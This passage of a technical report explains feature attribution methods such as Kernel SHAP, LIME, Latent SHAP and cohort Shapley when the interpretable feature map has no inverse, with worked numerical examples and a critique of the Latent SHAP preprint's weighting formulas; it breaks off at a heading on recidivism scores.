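# Explaining model predictions in human-interpretable features when the feature map has no inverse

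## Why attribution methods need a way back from features to inputs

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each feature a number, called its attribution, for how much it raised or lowered the output. These numbers are easy to understand when the features are a person's age and income. But many models take pixels, sound samples or encoded records as input, and hardly anyone can use an attribution for a single pixel. People would rather have explanations in terms of features they chose themselves. The standard methods can provide these only if there is a way to convert the chosen features back into inputs the model accepts.

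*Latent SHAP* (Bitton, Malach and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a classifier that decides from a photograph whether a face is attractive. Applying SHAP, a popular attribution method, to the pixels produced a heat map over the face. At best, such a map shows which parts of the picture the output is sensitive to, but not what about the mouth or the ears mattered. Attributions for "smiling", "arched eyebrows" and "wearing earrings" would come much closer to what a person wants to know.

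### The feature map and its inverse

The raw input is $x$, here the photograph's grid of colour values, and the explained model is $f$, so $f(x)$ is the classifier's score. The interpretable features $z$ are a short list such as (smiling: yes, earrings: no). The feature map $h$ computes that list from the photograph, so $z = h(x)$. For faces, $h$ would typically be a set of attribute detectors, one per feature.

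The literature uses $h$ for maps in both directions between raw inputs and interpretable features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, defines $h$ as the map from simplified inputs to original ones, but one of its theorems uses $h^{-1}$ where that definition calls for $h$. Bitton and colleagues describe $h$ as running from the raw input to the interpretable features, although one of their formulas keeps the older direction. This report uses $h$ for the map from raw input to interpretable features and $h^{-1}$ for the map back.

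Some feature maps have an exact inverse. The Fourier transform rewrites a signal as a sum of oscillations, and adding up those oscillations with their strengths and phases recovers the signal. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, use this to explain models that take raw signals as input. Since $x = h^{-1}(z)$, the composite function $f(h^{-1}(z))$ is the same model with frequencies as its inputs, so an attribution method can run on it directly. They use Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradient along a path from a neutral baseline to the input. They built a small network by hand to separate oscillations near 1 Hz from oscillations near 4 Hz. Attributions over time points peaked at regular intervals and explained very little, while attributions over frequencies identified the single component that the network responds to.

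They also tested a model that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. Deleting the top 3% of frequency features changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, compared with 10 for deleting the top 3% of time points. Part of that difference is expected, because a pulse signal is concentrated in a few frequencies and changes little when a few time points are removed. This is also the reason to explain such a model in frequencies.

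Principal component analysis is another invertible map, provided the analyst keeps every component. It replaces $d$ correlated measurements with $d$ uncorrelated combinations of them, $z = W^\top(x - \mu)$, where $\mu$ is the mean and $W$ is an orthogonal matrix, so $x = \mu + Wz$ recovers the measurements exactly. If the analyst keeps only ten components out of a hundred, no formula can recover the measurements exactly from those ten.

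Most of the features people ask for lose even more information than the truncated version. A "smiling" detector returns the same answer for millions of different photographs. A recording in which the heart beats at 60 and then at 80 has the same average rate as one with a steady 70, but a model that looks for irregular rhythms should treat the two very differently. A count of foreign purchases is the same for every account history that contains three of them. Bitton and colleagues observe that, in general, abstraction and aggregation, the operations that make features readable, map many low-level inputs to one high-level description. The resulting $h$ is easy to compute but has no inverse. Kechris and colleagues state that their method's guarantees do not cover such representations.

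For a one-way map, the expression $f(h^{-1}(z))$ may not be well defined, for two reasons. Usually many inputs have the features $z$, and $f$ may give a different output for each. Sometimes no input has them. For example, if we combine an average heart rate of 110 from one recording with a maximum of 95 from another, no recording can match the result, because an average can't exceed a maximum. Attribution methods produce such mixtures all the time because of the quantity they compute.

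### The Shapley value

That quantity, for SHAP and many of its relatives, is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In an explanation the features are the players and the prediction is what they share out. A coalition $S$ is a subset of the features, held at the values they have in the case being explained. A value function $v$ assigns to each coalition the output to expect when only those features are known. With $N$ for the set of all $n$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

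$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is the difference feature $i$ makes when it joins the coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all $n!$ orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So the formula averages what $i$ contributes when the features are added one at a time, over every possible order.

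In an invented example, a photographed face has two features, a smile and earrings. The average score over ordinary faces is 0.40, so $v(\varnothing) = 0.40$. The score is 0.60 when only the smile is known, 0.50 when only the earrings are known, and 0.80 for the actual photograph.

| Order of adding | Smiling contributes | Earrings contribute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smiling, then earrings | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 |
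| Earrings, then smiling | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 | 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The two averages add up to 0.40, the difference between the ordinary score and this one. Mathematicians call this property efficiency. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, list it with three others: two features that contribute equally get equal scores (symmetry), the Shapley value of a sum of games is the sum of their Shapley values (linearity), and a feature that never changes anything gets zero (the null player property). The Shapley value is the only division rule with all four. Shapley's own list had three axioms, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry, and the first covers both efficiency and the null player property. Lundberg and Lee proved a matching uniqueness result for explanations that are sums of one term per feature. Their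 conditions are that the terms add up to the prediction, that missing features get zero, and that a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes to rely on it more.

These theorems take $v$ as given, but most of the difficulty is in choosing it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sets out three common definitions. The marginal value function keeps the coalition's features fixed and fills in the others from a background dataset, a sample of ordinary cases, even if the resulting combination is implausible. The conditional value function averages the output over cases that share the coalition's values. The single-reference version fills in the other features from one fixed baseline. The marginal and conditional definitions agree in general only when the features are independent, and Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.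 The issue extends well beyond Shapley values. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) examined 26 explanation methods and found that all of them simulate removing features, and that how a method does this is one of three choices that define it.

In the two-feature example, the analyst can compute two of the four values of the value function from existing photographs. Averaging $f$ over the background photographs gives 0.40, and running $f$ on the photograph being explained gives 0.80. The other two values require photographs that the analyst doesn't have and that attribute detectors can't generate. On the marginal definition, for example, 0.60 is the average score of faces with this person's smile and other people's earrings or lack of them.

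### Where LIME and Kernel SHAP stop

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to $f$ near the case.

1. Write the case as a vector of interpretable features. In the original version this is a row of ones, each recording that some component is present.
2. Make many altered vectors $\tilde z$ by switching a random selection of the ones to zero.
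3. Turn each altered vector back into a raw input and run the explained model on it, which gives $f(h^{-1}(\tilde z))$.
4. Weight each altered vector by its closeness to the case, $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
5. Fit a linear model with only a few non-zero coefficients to the weighted outputs. The coefficients are the attributions.

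Only the third step needs the inverse. Ribeiro and colleagues cover it in half a sentence ("we recover the sample in the original representation"), which is reasonable for the features they had in mind. When the feature map has no inverse, an altered feature vector doesn't correspond to a definite input, so the linear model has no outputs to fit.

Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose algorithm in the SHAP paper, looks similar but aims at Shapley values. The version for interpretable features, as Bitton and colleagues lay it out, starts by drawing a background dataset of raw inputs and applying $h$ to each. For every coalition $S$, the algorithm then copies the explained case's values for the features in $S$ over the corresponding entries of each background vector. The results are hybrids, part this case and part some other. If $b$ is a background vector, $B$ the set of them and $\bar S$ the features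 outside the coalition, the value of the coalition is

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} f\bigl(h^{-1}(z_S, b_{\bar S})\bigr).$$

Again, $f$ has to run on a feature vector that did not come from an input, so the calculation cannot continue without $h^{-1}$. The earlier steps need only $h$, and the rest is ordinary regression.

That regression fits a linear function of coalition membership (1 if the feature is in, 0 if not) to the values $v(S)$. Lundberg and Lee showed that its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values if each coalition gets the weight

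$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, which forces the fit to pass through both. The Latent SHAP paper instead prints the weight from the Shapley formula, which is a different function of coalition size. In the two-feature example, the fit must start at 0.40 and the two coefficients must sum to 0.40. Fitting each single-feature coalition exactly would give coefficients of 0.20 for the smile and 0.10 for the earrings, which sum to 0.10 less than required. Because the two coalitions have equal weight, least squares splits the shortfall evenly and returns 0.25 and 0.15, as before.

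A computer can work through all 32,768 coalitions of fifteen features, but a photograph has far too many pixels to try every subset. Short lists of readable features should therefore suit Shapley values better than raw inputs do, but the outputs for the hybrids are missing.

There is a wrinkle here that matters for the alternatives. Lundberg and Lee actually define SHAP values with the conditional value function, and fill in the missing features independently of the coalition only as an approximation. Covert and colleagues go further and argue that the conditional definition is the only way of removing features that agrees with the axioms of probability. Carried over to interpretable features it reads

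$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid h_S(X) = z_S\bigr],$$

the average output over inputs whose features in $S$ match those of the case, and no inverse appears in it. So the conditional definition survives a one-way map, and it is the usual approximation that fails. The difficulty moves to estimation: ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 combinations, and a background dataset of a thousand photographs will have few matches, or none, for many of the larger coalitions.

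### Superpixels and the rule for redrawing

LIME and SHAP have nonetheless produced many explanations of image classifiers by using superpixels, contiguous patches of similar pixels that a segmentation algorithm cuts out of the image. Each patch is one interpretable feature, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. To turn a row of ones and zeros back into an image, the software keeps the original pixels in each patch marked 1 and fills each patch marked 0 with a plain colour. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, point out that this gives a uniquely defined inverse for the image in question, once the user has fixed the colour. The same method works wherever the features are pieces of the input. Pollard and Wray used it to explain how six vision-language models answer questions about videos. Their features are whole frames and single words,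 and they replace absent frames with zeros and absent words with blank space.

"Smiling" isn't a piece of a photograph in that sense. Painting over the mouth produces a face with no mouth, but the coalition requires a face that isn't smiling. Ribeiro and colleagues recognized this limit and gave the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". The sepia covers the whole picture, so no list of present and absent patches can express it.

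Even where a redrawing rule exists, the choice of rule affects the explanation, as Sokol and Flach (2024) argue in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*. They describe "removing" a patch as an ill-defined operation, because image classifiers can't accept an image with a hole in it, so something has to fill the hole. Their example is a photograph that a classifier labels "Eskimo dog" with 84% probability. They divided it into 11 superpixels and covered all but one. The probability fell only to 78% when they filled each covered patch with its own average colour, but it fell to 56% with a different random colour for each patch and to 15% with black. An explainer that used average colours would therefore attribute almost no influence on the label to most of the dog.

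Because one photograph is weak evidence, Sokol and Flach repeated the exercise on ImageNet images with eleven colouring rules and between 5 and 40 patches per image, hiding patches in 100 random patterns at each step. The average-colour rule hid the least, and it hid less as the patches got smaller, because a small patch is often nearly uniform and painting it with its own average changes almost nothing. The other rules, including black, white and bright pink, gave similar results. The choice among plain colours therefore made little difference on average, and the harm came mainly from one popular rule, which is more reassuring than the dog photograph suggests. But an explanation concerns a single image, where the choice may still matter. Sokol and Flach leave open how to choose a colour that favours no class, given that a blue patch, for instance, may look like sky or water.

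They use the finding to question a well-known result from the LIME paper, in which explanations showed that a classifier told wolves from Eskimo dogs by the snow in the background. A patch of snow filled with its average colour still looks like snow, so the explainer may not detect any change. The concern is fair, but it seems to strengthen the result, because a rule that fails to remove snow should make LIME understate the snow's influence, and the explanations still found it. The concern also depends on which rule the experiment used. Sokol and Flach describe LIME as filling patches with their mean colour, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues write of greyed-out patches, and Lundberg and Lee of an average of neighbouring pixels.

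Tables of numbers are harder to map back to inputs than patches, but easier than smiles. LIME sorts a numerical column into ranges, so a feature might be "sugar content between 40 and 80 grams". This map has no inverse, since 45 and 70 fall in the same range. The binary version loses more information, because "absent" covers both everything below 40 and everything from 80 up. To get back to an input, the software picks a random value from a suitable range and runs the model on it. Sokol and Flach object that this makes explanations vary from run to run. Still, drawing a random number between 40 and 80 is feasible, and much easier than drawing a random photograph from all those that show this person without the smile.

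Researchers have proposed several ways to work without a redrawing rule. Latent SHAP estimates the output for a hybrid from the model's outputs on inputs whose features lie close to it. *Toward Practical Human-Interpretable Explanations* (Malach, Meiseles and colleagues, 2025) has since applied it to language and cybersecurity models as well as images. Cohort Shapley averages the outputs of real cases that resemble the explained case on the features in the coalition, so it needs no hybrids. A surrogate is a simpler model that learns to predict $f(x)$ from $h(x)$, so it can supply an output for any feature vector. Generators produce an actual input with the wanted features, and editing methods alter an existing input until it has them. The explained model can then run on the result.

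## Latent SHAP: estimating the missing outputs from a statistical relation

Kernel SHAP needs an input with a hybrid's features only to run the explained model on it and average the output with others. An analyst who could estimate the output directly from the features would not need the input. Bitton and colleagues built Latent SHAP on this idea. They argue that a one-way map is enough as long as the raw inputs and the interpretable features are statistically related.

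### The case for doing without an inverse

Suppose a hybrid for the attractiveness classifier describes a smiling face with earrings and no hat. The analyst can collect photographs, run the attribute detectors on them, select those that fit the description, and average the classifier's scores for them. This requires $h$ and $f$, which run on any photograph, but not $h^{-1}$. Nobody has to label anything by hand, so once the photographs are collected, the rest takes only computing time. When few photographs fit the description exactly, the analyst can also use ones that nearly fit, which makes the problem an ordinary regression of $f(x)$ on $h(x)$.

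Averaging also makes sense because, without an inverse, many photographs can match the same description. Redrawing a single face would mean choosing its age, hair and lighting as well, and the explanation would depend on those choices. Averaging over many faces reduces that dependence. When the feature map has an inverse, only one input fits each description, so the average is $f(h^{-1}(z))$ and the method aims at the same attributions as Kernel SHAP.

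Latent SHAP also requires only that the explained model accept inputs and return outputs, so an analyst could use it on a commercial service that returns only a score. Malach and colleagues contrast it with concept-based methods, which typically require direct access to the model.

Individual estimates will contain errors, but errors in different directions tend to cancel because each coalition's value is an average over the whole background dataset, and each attribution is an average over many coalitions. The preprint's formula, however, also produces an error that always goes in the same direction, which averaging does not remove.

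### The eight phases

Latent SHAP creates two sets of hybrids, one from raw inputs and one from feature vectors. The case being explained is $x$, and its features are $z = h(x)$.

1. Draw a background dataset of $m$ raw inputs $r$ from the distribution of the training data.
2. Apply $h$ to each of them, which gives $m$ background feature vectors $b = h(r)$.
3. Make both kinds of hybrid. For each of $k$ subsets $T$ of the raw features (sets of pixels, for example), copy the explained case's values into every background input, which gives spliced inputs $\tilde x = (x_T, r_{\bar T})$. For each coalition $S$ of interpretable features, do the same with the feature vectors, which gives feature hybrids $\tilde z = (z_S, b_{\bar S})$.
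4. Run both $h$ and $f$ on every spliced input. The resulting $km$ pairs $\bigl(h(\tilde x_i), f(\tilde x_i)\bigr)$ form the latent background dataset.
5. Compute how close each pair's features lie to each feature hybrid, using the same proximity function as LIME:
$$M_{ij} = \exp\bigl(-D(h(\tilde x_i), \tilde z_j)^2/\sigma^2\bigr).$$
6. Estimate the output for each feature hybrid as a weighted average of the known outputs. The weights come from a softmax, which exponentiates every entry and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one:
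$$\hat f(\tilde z_j) = \sum_i w_{ij}\, f(\tilde x_i), \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(M_{ij})}{\sum_l \exp(M_{lj})}.$$
7. Average the estimates within each coalition:
$$\hat v(S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_b \hat f(z_S, b_{\bar S}).$$
8. Fit a linear function of coalition membership to the values $\hat v(S)$, with a weight for each coalition. Its coefficients are the attributions.

In the seventh phase, the preprint divides the list of estimates by its length without first adding the estimates up. The missing sum is presumably a mistake, since the Kernel SHAP formula that this step replaces has one.

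The background inputs alone could supply pairs $(h(r), f(r))$, but the splicing in phases 3 and 4 adds pairs between the background and the explained case, where many of the feature hybrids should also lie. However, the resulting latent dataset serves only one case. With 200 background photographs and 100 pixel subsets, the analyst runs $f$ and $h$ on 20,000 spliced photographs, and has to repeat the splicing and the runs for the next face.

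The feature hybrids take much less computation. Ten interpretable features give 1,024 coalitions and 204,800 hybrids, but these require only distance calculations, because $\hat f$ supplies their outputs. This helps when there are too many features to evaluate every coalition and the software has to sample. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, studied the error that such sampling causes. They repeated Kernel SHAP 250 times on one prediction from census income data and found that nearly all of the error was random variation, which more samples reduce, rather than bias. They also found that pairing each sampled coalition with its complement makes the estimates converge faster. In Latent SHAP an analyst can evaluate many more coalitions, so the accuracy of $\hat f$ matters more than the sampling.

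### Kernel regression followed by Kernel SHAP

The estimate in phase 6 belongs to a family that goes back to 1964, when Nadaraya and Watson each published what is now the standard form of kernel regression. Given known pairs $(z_i, y_i)$, their estimator predicts the output at a new point $z$ as

$$\hat f(z) = \frac{\sum_i K(z - z_i)\, y_i}{\sum_i K(z - z_i)}.$$

The kernel $K$ decreases with distance. The usual choice is the Gaussian, $K(u) = \exp(-\|u\|^2/\sigma^2)$, whose width $\sigma$ controls how quickly a case loses influence as it gets less similar. (Many texts put $2\sigma^2$ in the denominator, so a width of 1 here is about 0.71 in their convention.) In Latent SHAP, $z_i$ is $h(\tilde x_i)$ and $y_i$ is $f(\tilde x_i)$.

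The last two phases are the same as in Kernel SHAP, except that $\hat f(z)$ replaces $f(h^{-1}(z))$. The attributions therefore explain $\hat f$, a second model that takes interpretable features as its inputs, and they explain $f$ only to the extent that $\hat f$ approximates it.

This reading makes it possible to work out what Latent SHAP would compute with unlimited data. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, cites a 1982 proof by Mack and Silverman that the Nadaraya–Watson estimator is consistent, meaning that it converges to the true average output at each point. The analyst has to narrow the width at a suitable rate as the data grow. For Latent SHAP, the average in question is

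$$\mu(z) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(\tilde X) \mid h(\tilde X) = z\bigr],$$

where $\tilde X$ is a randomly drawn spliced input. The value function approaches the average of $\mu(z_S, b_{\bar S})$ over the background. This combines two of the definitions that Sarpong and Commey list: it handles the interpretable features outside the coalition as the marginal definition does, and everything that the features don't record as the conditional definition does.

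Averaging resolves the first reason $f(h^{-1}(z))$ can be undefined, which is that many inputs can have the same features. It does not resolve the second, because $\mu$ is also undefined at a hybrid that no input matches, such as the impossible pair of heart rates. The estimator still returns a number there, based on the nearest recordings, with no indication that $\mu$ is undefined.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, also use softmax weights, as phase 6 does. Their attention step uses these weights to combine stored values according to how relevant each one is to a query. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is Gaussian kernel regression when all the vectors have length one. Half the squared distance between two such vectors is one minus their inner product. Exponentiating the inner product, suitably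 scaled, therefore gives the Gaussian weight times a constant, which cancels when the weights are normalized.

The exponential inside the softmax produces the Gaussian there. The preprint applies the softmax to $M_{ij}$, which is already an exponential, and so exponentiates twice.

### A four-point example

An invented example with two yes-or-no features, smiling and wearing a hat, shows how much difference this makes. The latent dataset has four pairs, one for each combination of features, and the same four feature vectors are the background. The face being explained has both features. Because the dataset covers every combination, the analyst can look up the exact output of every hybrid. The estimates on the right use a width of 1.

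| Smiling | Hat | Known output | Estimate with the preprint's weights | Estimate with Gaussian weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.385 | 0.295 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.436 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.506 | 0.539 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.572 | 0.665 |

Start with exact lookup. The empty coalition has the average of all four outputs, 0.475. Fixing the smile leaves hybrids with and without a hat, so its value is the average of 0.6 and 0.9, or 0.75. Fixing the hat gives the average of 0.3 and 0.9, or 0.60. The full coalition has 0.90. The Shapley values are

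$$\phi_{\text{smile}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(0.75 - 0.475) + (0.90 - 0.60)\bigr] = 0.2875,$$
$$\phi_{\text{hat}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(0.60 - 0.475) + (0.90 - 0.75)\bigr] = 0.1375.$$

Now the preprint's weights. Squared distances between the four vectors are 0, 1 or 2, so the proximities are 1, 0.368 or 0.135. Exponentiating again gives 2.718, 1.445 and 1.145. Each vector has one exact match, two neighbours that differ in one feature and one opposite, and after normalization these get weights of 0.403, 0.214 (each) and 0.170. The estimate for the explained face is

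$$0.403 \times 0.9 + 0.214 \times (0.6 + 0.3) + 0.170 \times 0.1 \approx 0.572,$$

although the latent dataset contains that very combination with an output of 0.9. The four coalition values become 0.475, 0.539, 0.504 and 0.572, and the attributions come out at 0.066 for the smile and 0.031 for the hat. The proportions are nearly right, but the attributions are less than a quarter of their proper size.

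The reason is that a proximity always lies between 0 and 1, so its exponential lies between 1 and $e \approx 2.718$. An exact match can never count more than 2.718 times as much as the least similar case in the dataset, and every estimate ends up close to the overall average. Narrowing the width barely helps:

| Width | Preprint's weights: smile, hat | Gaussian weights: smile, hat |
| --- | --- | --- |
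| Close to 0 | 0.086, 0.041 | 0.288, 0.138 |
| 0.5 | 0.086, 0.041 | 0.277, 0.132 |
| 1 | 0.066, 0.031 | 0.130, 0.060 |
| 2 | 0.028, 0.013 | 0.034, 0.016 |

With Gaussian weights, a narrow width recovers the exact answer, but the preprint's weights recover at most 30% of it here. Consistency also fails, because neither more data nor tuning can remove the limit of 2.718.

With the preprint's weights, attributions shrink more as the number of features grows. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no features, all 1,024 combinations are equally common, and the model's output is a sum of one effect per feature. Gaussian weights multiply every attribution by $(1-q)/(1+q)$, where $q = e^{-1/\sigma^2}$ is the weight of a case that differs in one feature. At width 1, this reduces each attribution to 46% of its true size, however many features there are. The preprint's weights reduce it to about 1% at width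 1 and about 4% at the best possible width. For any data with outputs between 0 and 1, the attributions also cannot sum to more than $(e-1)/(e+1)$, or 0.46, but for a face that scores 0.95 against an average of 0.40, they should sum to 0.55.

Using the known output of 0.9 for the full coalition and keeping the estimates for the rest corrects the total but distorts the proportions, which were the only thing the preprint's weights had nearly right. The attributions then sum to 0.425, with 0.230 for the smile and 0.195 for the hat. The regression divides the shortfall equally between the two features, so the hat's share of the total rises from 32% to 46%.

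All this follows from the formula in the 2022 preprint, but the software behind its experiments may well have used a different one. The preprint calls $M$ a "distance matrix", and if its entries were $-D^2/\sigma^2$, the softmax would give exactly the Gaussian weights. A notation error seems the most likely explanation. The preprint's test results can't show which formula the software used, because they measure agreement by cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two lists of attributions and ignores their size. In the four-point example, the cosine similarity between the shrunken attributions and the exact ones is above 0.999.

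Anyone implementing the method from the preprint should use the Gaussian weights. The preprint also offers cosine similarity as a possible $D$, but the formula requires a distance, and using a similarity instead can give the best matches the lowest proximity. The LatentSHAPExplainer in the code library shap_enhanced is a different method despite its name, because it takes a decoder that maps features back to inputs, as well as an encoder.

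### The coalition weight

The weight in phase 8 has a similar problem. The preprint replaces the weight $\pi(S)$ of Lundberg and Lee with the factor from the Shapley formula. This factor equals $\pi(S)$ multiplied by $|S|/(n-1)$, so it shifts weight towards large coalitions. With ten features, a coalition of nine gets nine times the weight of a coalition of one, whereas the standard weight is the same for both. The printed weight is also undefined for the full coalition, because its term $(n-|S|-1)!$ becomes $(-1)!$. This doesn't happen in the Shapley formula, because its coalitions always exclude the feature being evaluated.

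The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight in the standard weighting, and Covert and Lee treat these weights as two exact constraints on the fit. If an implementation of Latent SHAP does the same but uses the printed weight for the other coalitions, nothing changes with two features, because both single-feature coalitions get a weight of one half.

With three features, the results do change. Let the output be 1 when the first two features are both in the coalition and 0 otherwise, so the third feature has no effect. The Shapley values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The fit with the printed weight gives 5/9, 5/9 and −1/9, so the irrelevant third feature appears to lower the output.

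*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that LIME's exponential weights divide non-linear effects among the features quite differently from the standard Shapley kernel. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), a thesis, formally works out the proof behind the standard kernel. The practical risk of using a different weight is small, though, because software that passes $\hat f$ to an existing Kernel SHAP library gets the library's weight. Using the library does not avoid the problem with the softmax.

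### What the method takes for granted

Bitton and colleagues assume that raw inputs and interpretable features have a statistical relationship, and that a linear combination of known samples can model a feature hybrid. The first assumption is almost always true, because $h$ computes the features from the input. But it isn't enough for the estimates, which also need the features to be related to the *output*. That relation can be weak even when the detectors are perfect, if the model depends on things the features leave out.

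The second part leaves out a step, because the preprint describes combining inputs while the algorithm combines outputs. If $f$ were linear, the two would give the same result. For a neural network they agree only roughly, and only when the combination is limited to similar cases. The weights are positive and sum to one, so an estimate can't fall outside the range of the known outputs. Even when a hybrid combines several favourable features that no spliced input has together, its estimate can't exceed the highest output in the latent dataset.

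The method also requires nearby feature vectors to have similar average outputs, which the preprint does not mention. This smoothness is plausible for heart rates of 70 and 72, but much less so for yes-or-no features, where even the closest different vectors differ in an entire feature, such as whether the face is smiling. In the Gaussian columns of the tables, the smile's attribution falls from 0.288 to 0.130 at width 1 because the estimator mixes in so many faces without the smile. A narrow width avoids this but requires many more exact matches.

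"Close" also depends on the units. In Latent SHAP, a difference of ten beats per minute adds 100 to the squared distance and a difference in a yes-or-no feature adds 1, so the analyst has to rescale the features first. Even then, a feature that has no effect on $f$ counts as much towards similarity as one that does. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) points out that kernel regression defines similarity by geometric distance alone, whereas attention learns from the outputs which differences matter.

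Smoothness helps little without enough cases near each hybrid. The face experiment in the preprint has 39 yes-or-no features, which allow about 550 billion combinations, so most hybrids will have no exact match and many will have no close one. *Dive into Deep Learning* notes that a case's weight in kernel regression depends on both how similar it is and how many similar cases there are. At width 1, three faces that each differ from the hybrid in one feature together outweigh one exact match. Splicing produces many more pairs, but they add less information than their number suggests, because a hundred splices of the same two photographs have much in common.

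Santos and colleagues describe a related problem in attention, where many weak contributions from irrelevant positions dilute the relevant ones. They study kernels that give zero weight to anything beyond a certain distance. With the simplest of these, the estimate is zero divided by zero when no case lies within range, whereas a Gaussian kernel always returns a number. They treat the undefined estimate as a defect to fix, which is reasonable for a language model because it has to produce some output. For an explanation it could be an advantage, because the analyst could see which hybrids have no data behind them.

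The remaining assumption is that $f$ and $h$ give sensible outputs on spliced raw inputs. A photograph with a patch of pixels from another face may be unlike anything in either network's training data, yet the regression uses both outputs as if they were reliable.

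## Using only real cases: cohort averages and surrogates

Latent SHAP runs the explained model on artificial inputs. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, argue that people can't trust an explanation that relies on unlikely or impossible inputs. In their tabular examples, combining columns from different people can produce a patient whose systolic blood pressure is below the diastolic, or somebody who finished high school before being born. A model's output for such a person may be meaningless.

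Mase and colleagues' remedy is to compute Shapley values only from observed cases. This is stricter than the argument requires, since many unrecorded combinations are possible. But they see no reliable way to tell from a sample which unobserved cases are possible, so they exclude them all.

### Cohort Shapley

They call the method cohort Shapley, and first proposed it in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2020). For each feature, the analyst decides which cases count as similar to the explained case $t$. The cohort $C_t(S)$ then contains every case that is similar to $t$ on all the features in $S$, whatever its other features are. The value of a coalition is the mean prediction over its cohort:

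$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|C_t(S)|}\sum_{i \in C_t(S)} f(x_i).$$

The empty coalition's cohort is the whole dataset. Adding a feature to the coalition removes the cases that don't match the target case on that feature, and the feature matters if this changes the cohort's mean prediction a lot. The usual Shapley formula turns these means into attributions. Mase and colleagues describe this as changing what we know about a case instead of changing its values. For example, the calculation measures how much the average prediction changes once we learn a person's age, without replacing that age with someone else's.

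If "similar" means "equal", this is the conditional value function, computed directly from the dataset. It uses one prediction per case, so the analyst can work from a file of old predictions without access to $f$.

Mase and colleagues illustrate the method with three yes-or-no variables and two models, $f_1 = x_1 - 2x_2$ and $f_2 = x_1x_2(1-x_3)$. They explain the models' predictions for case 1.

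| Case | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $f_1$ | $f_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

First suppose that all eight combinations are possible and equally common. Then suppose that case 7 is impossible, so that it drops out of every cohort. The means of $f_1$ are:

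| Coalition | Cohort | Mean with all eight cases | Mean without case 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1 to 8 | −1/2 | −3/7 |
| $x_1$ | 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1 | −1 |
| $x_2$ | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_3$ | 1, 3, 5, 7 | −1/2 | −1/3 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 1, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1, x_3$ | 1, 3 | −1 | −1 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | 1, 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| all three | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With all eight cases, learning that $x_1 = 0$ lowers the mean by 1/2 whatever else we know, and learning that $x_2 = 0$ raises it by 1. Learning $x_3$ changes nothing. The attributions are therefore −1/2, 1 and 0. They add up to 1/2, which is the prediction of 0 minus the average of −1/2.

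Without case 7, $x_3$ still changes nothing if it joins after another variable. But in two of the six orders it joins first, and then the mean moves from −3/7 to −1/3. So

$$\phi_3 = \tfrac{2}{6}\left(-\tfrac13 + \tfrac37\right) = \tfrac{2}{63} \approx 0.03,$$

while $x_1$ gets −0.55 and $x_2$ gets 0.95. The formula for $f_1$ doesn't contain $x_3$, but $x_3$ now carries a little information about the variables that it does contain. Whether it deserves credit for that is a question for a later section.

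Kernel SHAP would give $x_3$ exactly zero here, because changing $x_3$ never changes $f_1$. It does worse on $f_2$, which is 1 for the impossible case, case 7, and 0 for every other. Cohort Shapley gives all three variables zero because $f_2$ doesn't vary across the seven possible cases. Kernel SHAP, with the same seven cases as its background, copies $x_3 = 0$ from case 1 into case 8, which recreates case 7, and the model returns 1. Kernel SHAP therefore attributes 1/21 to $x_3$ and −1/42 to each of the other variables, explaining variation that doesn't occur among the possible cases.

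### Recidivism scores

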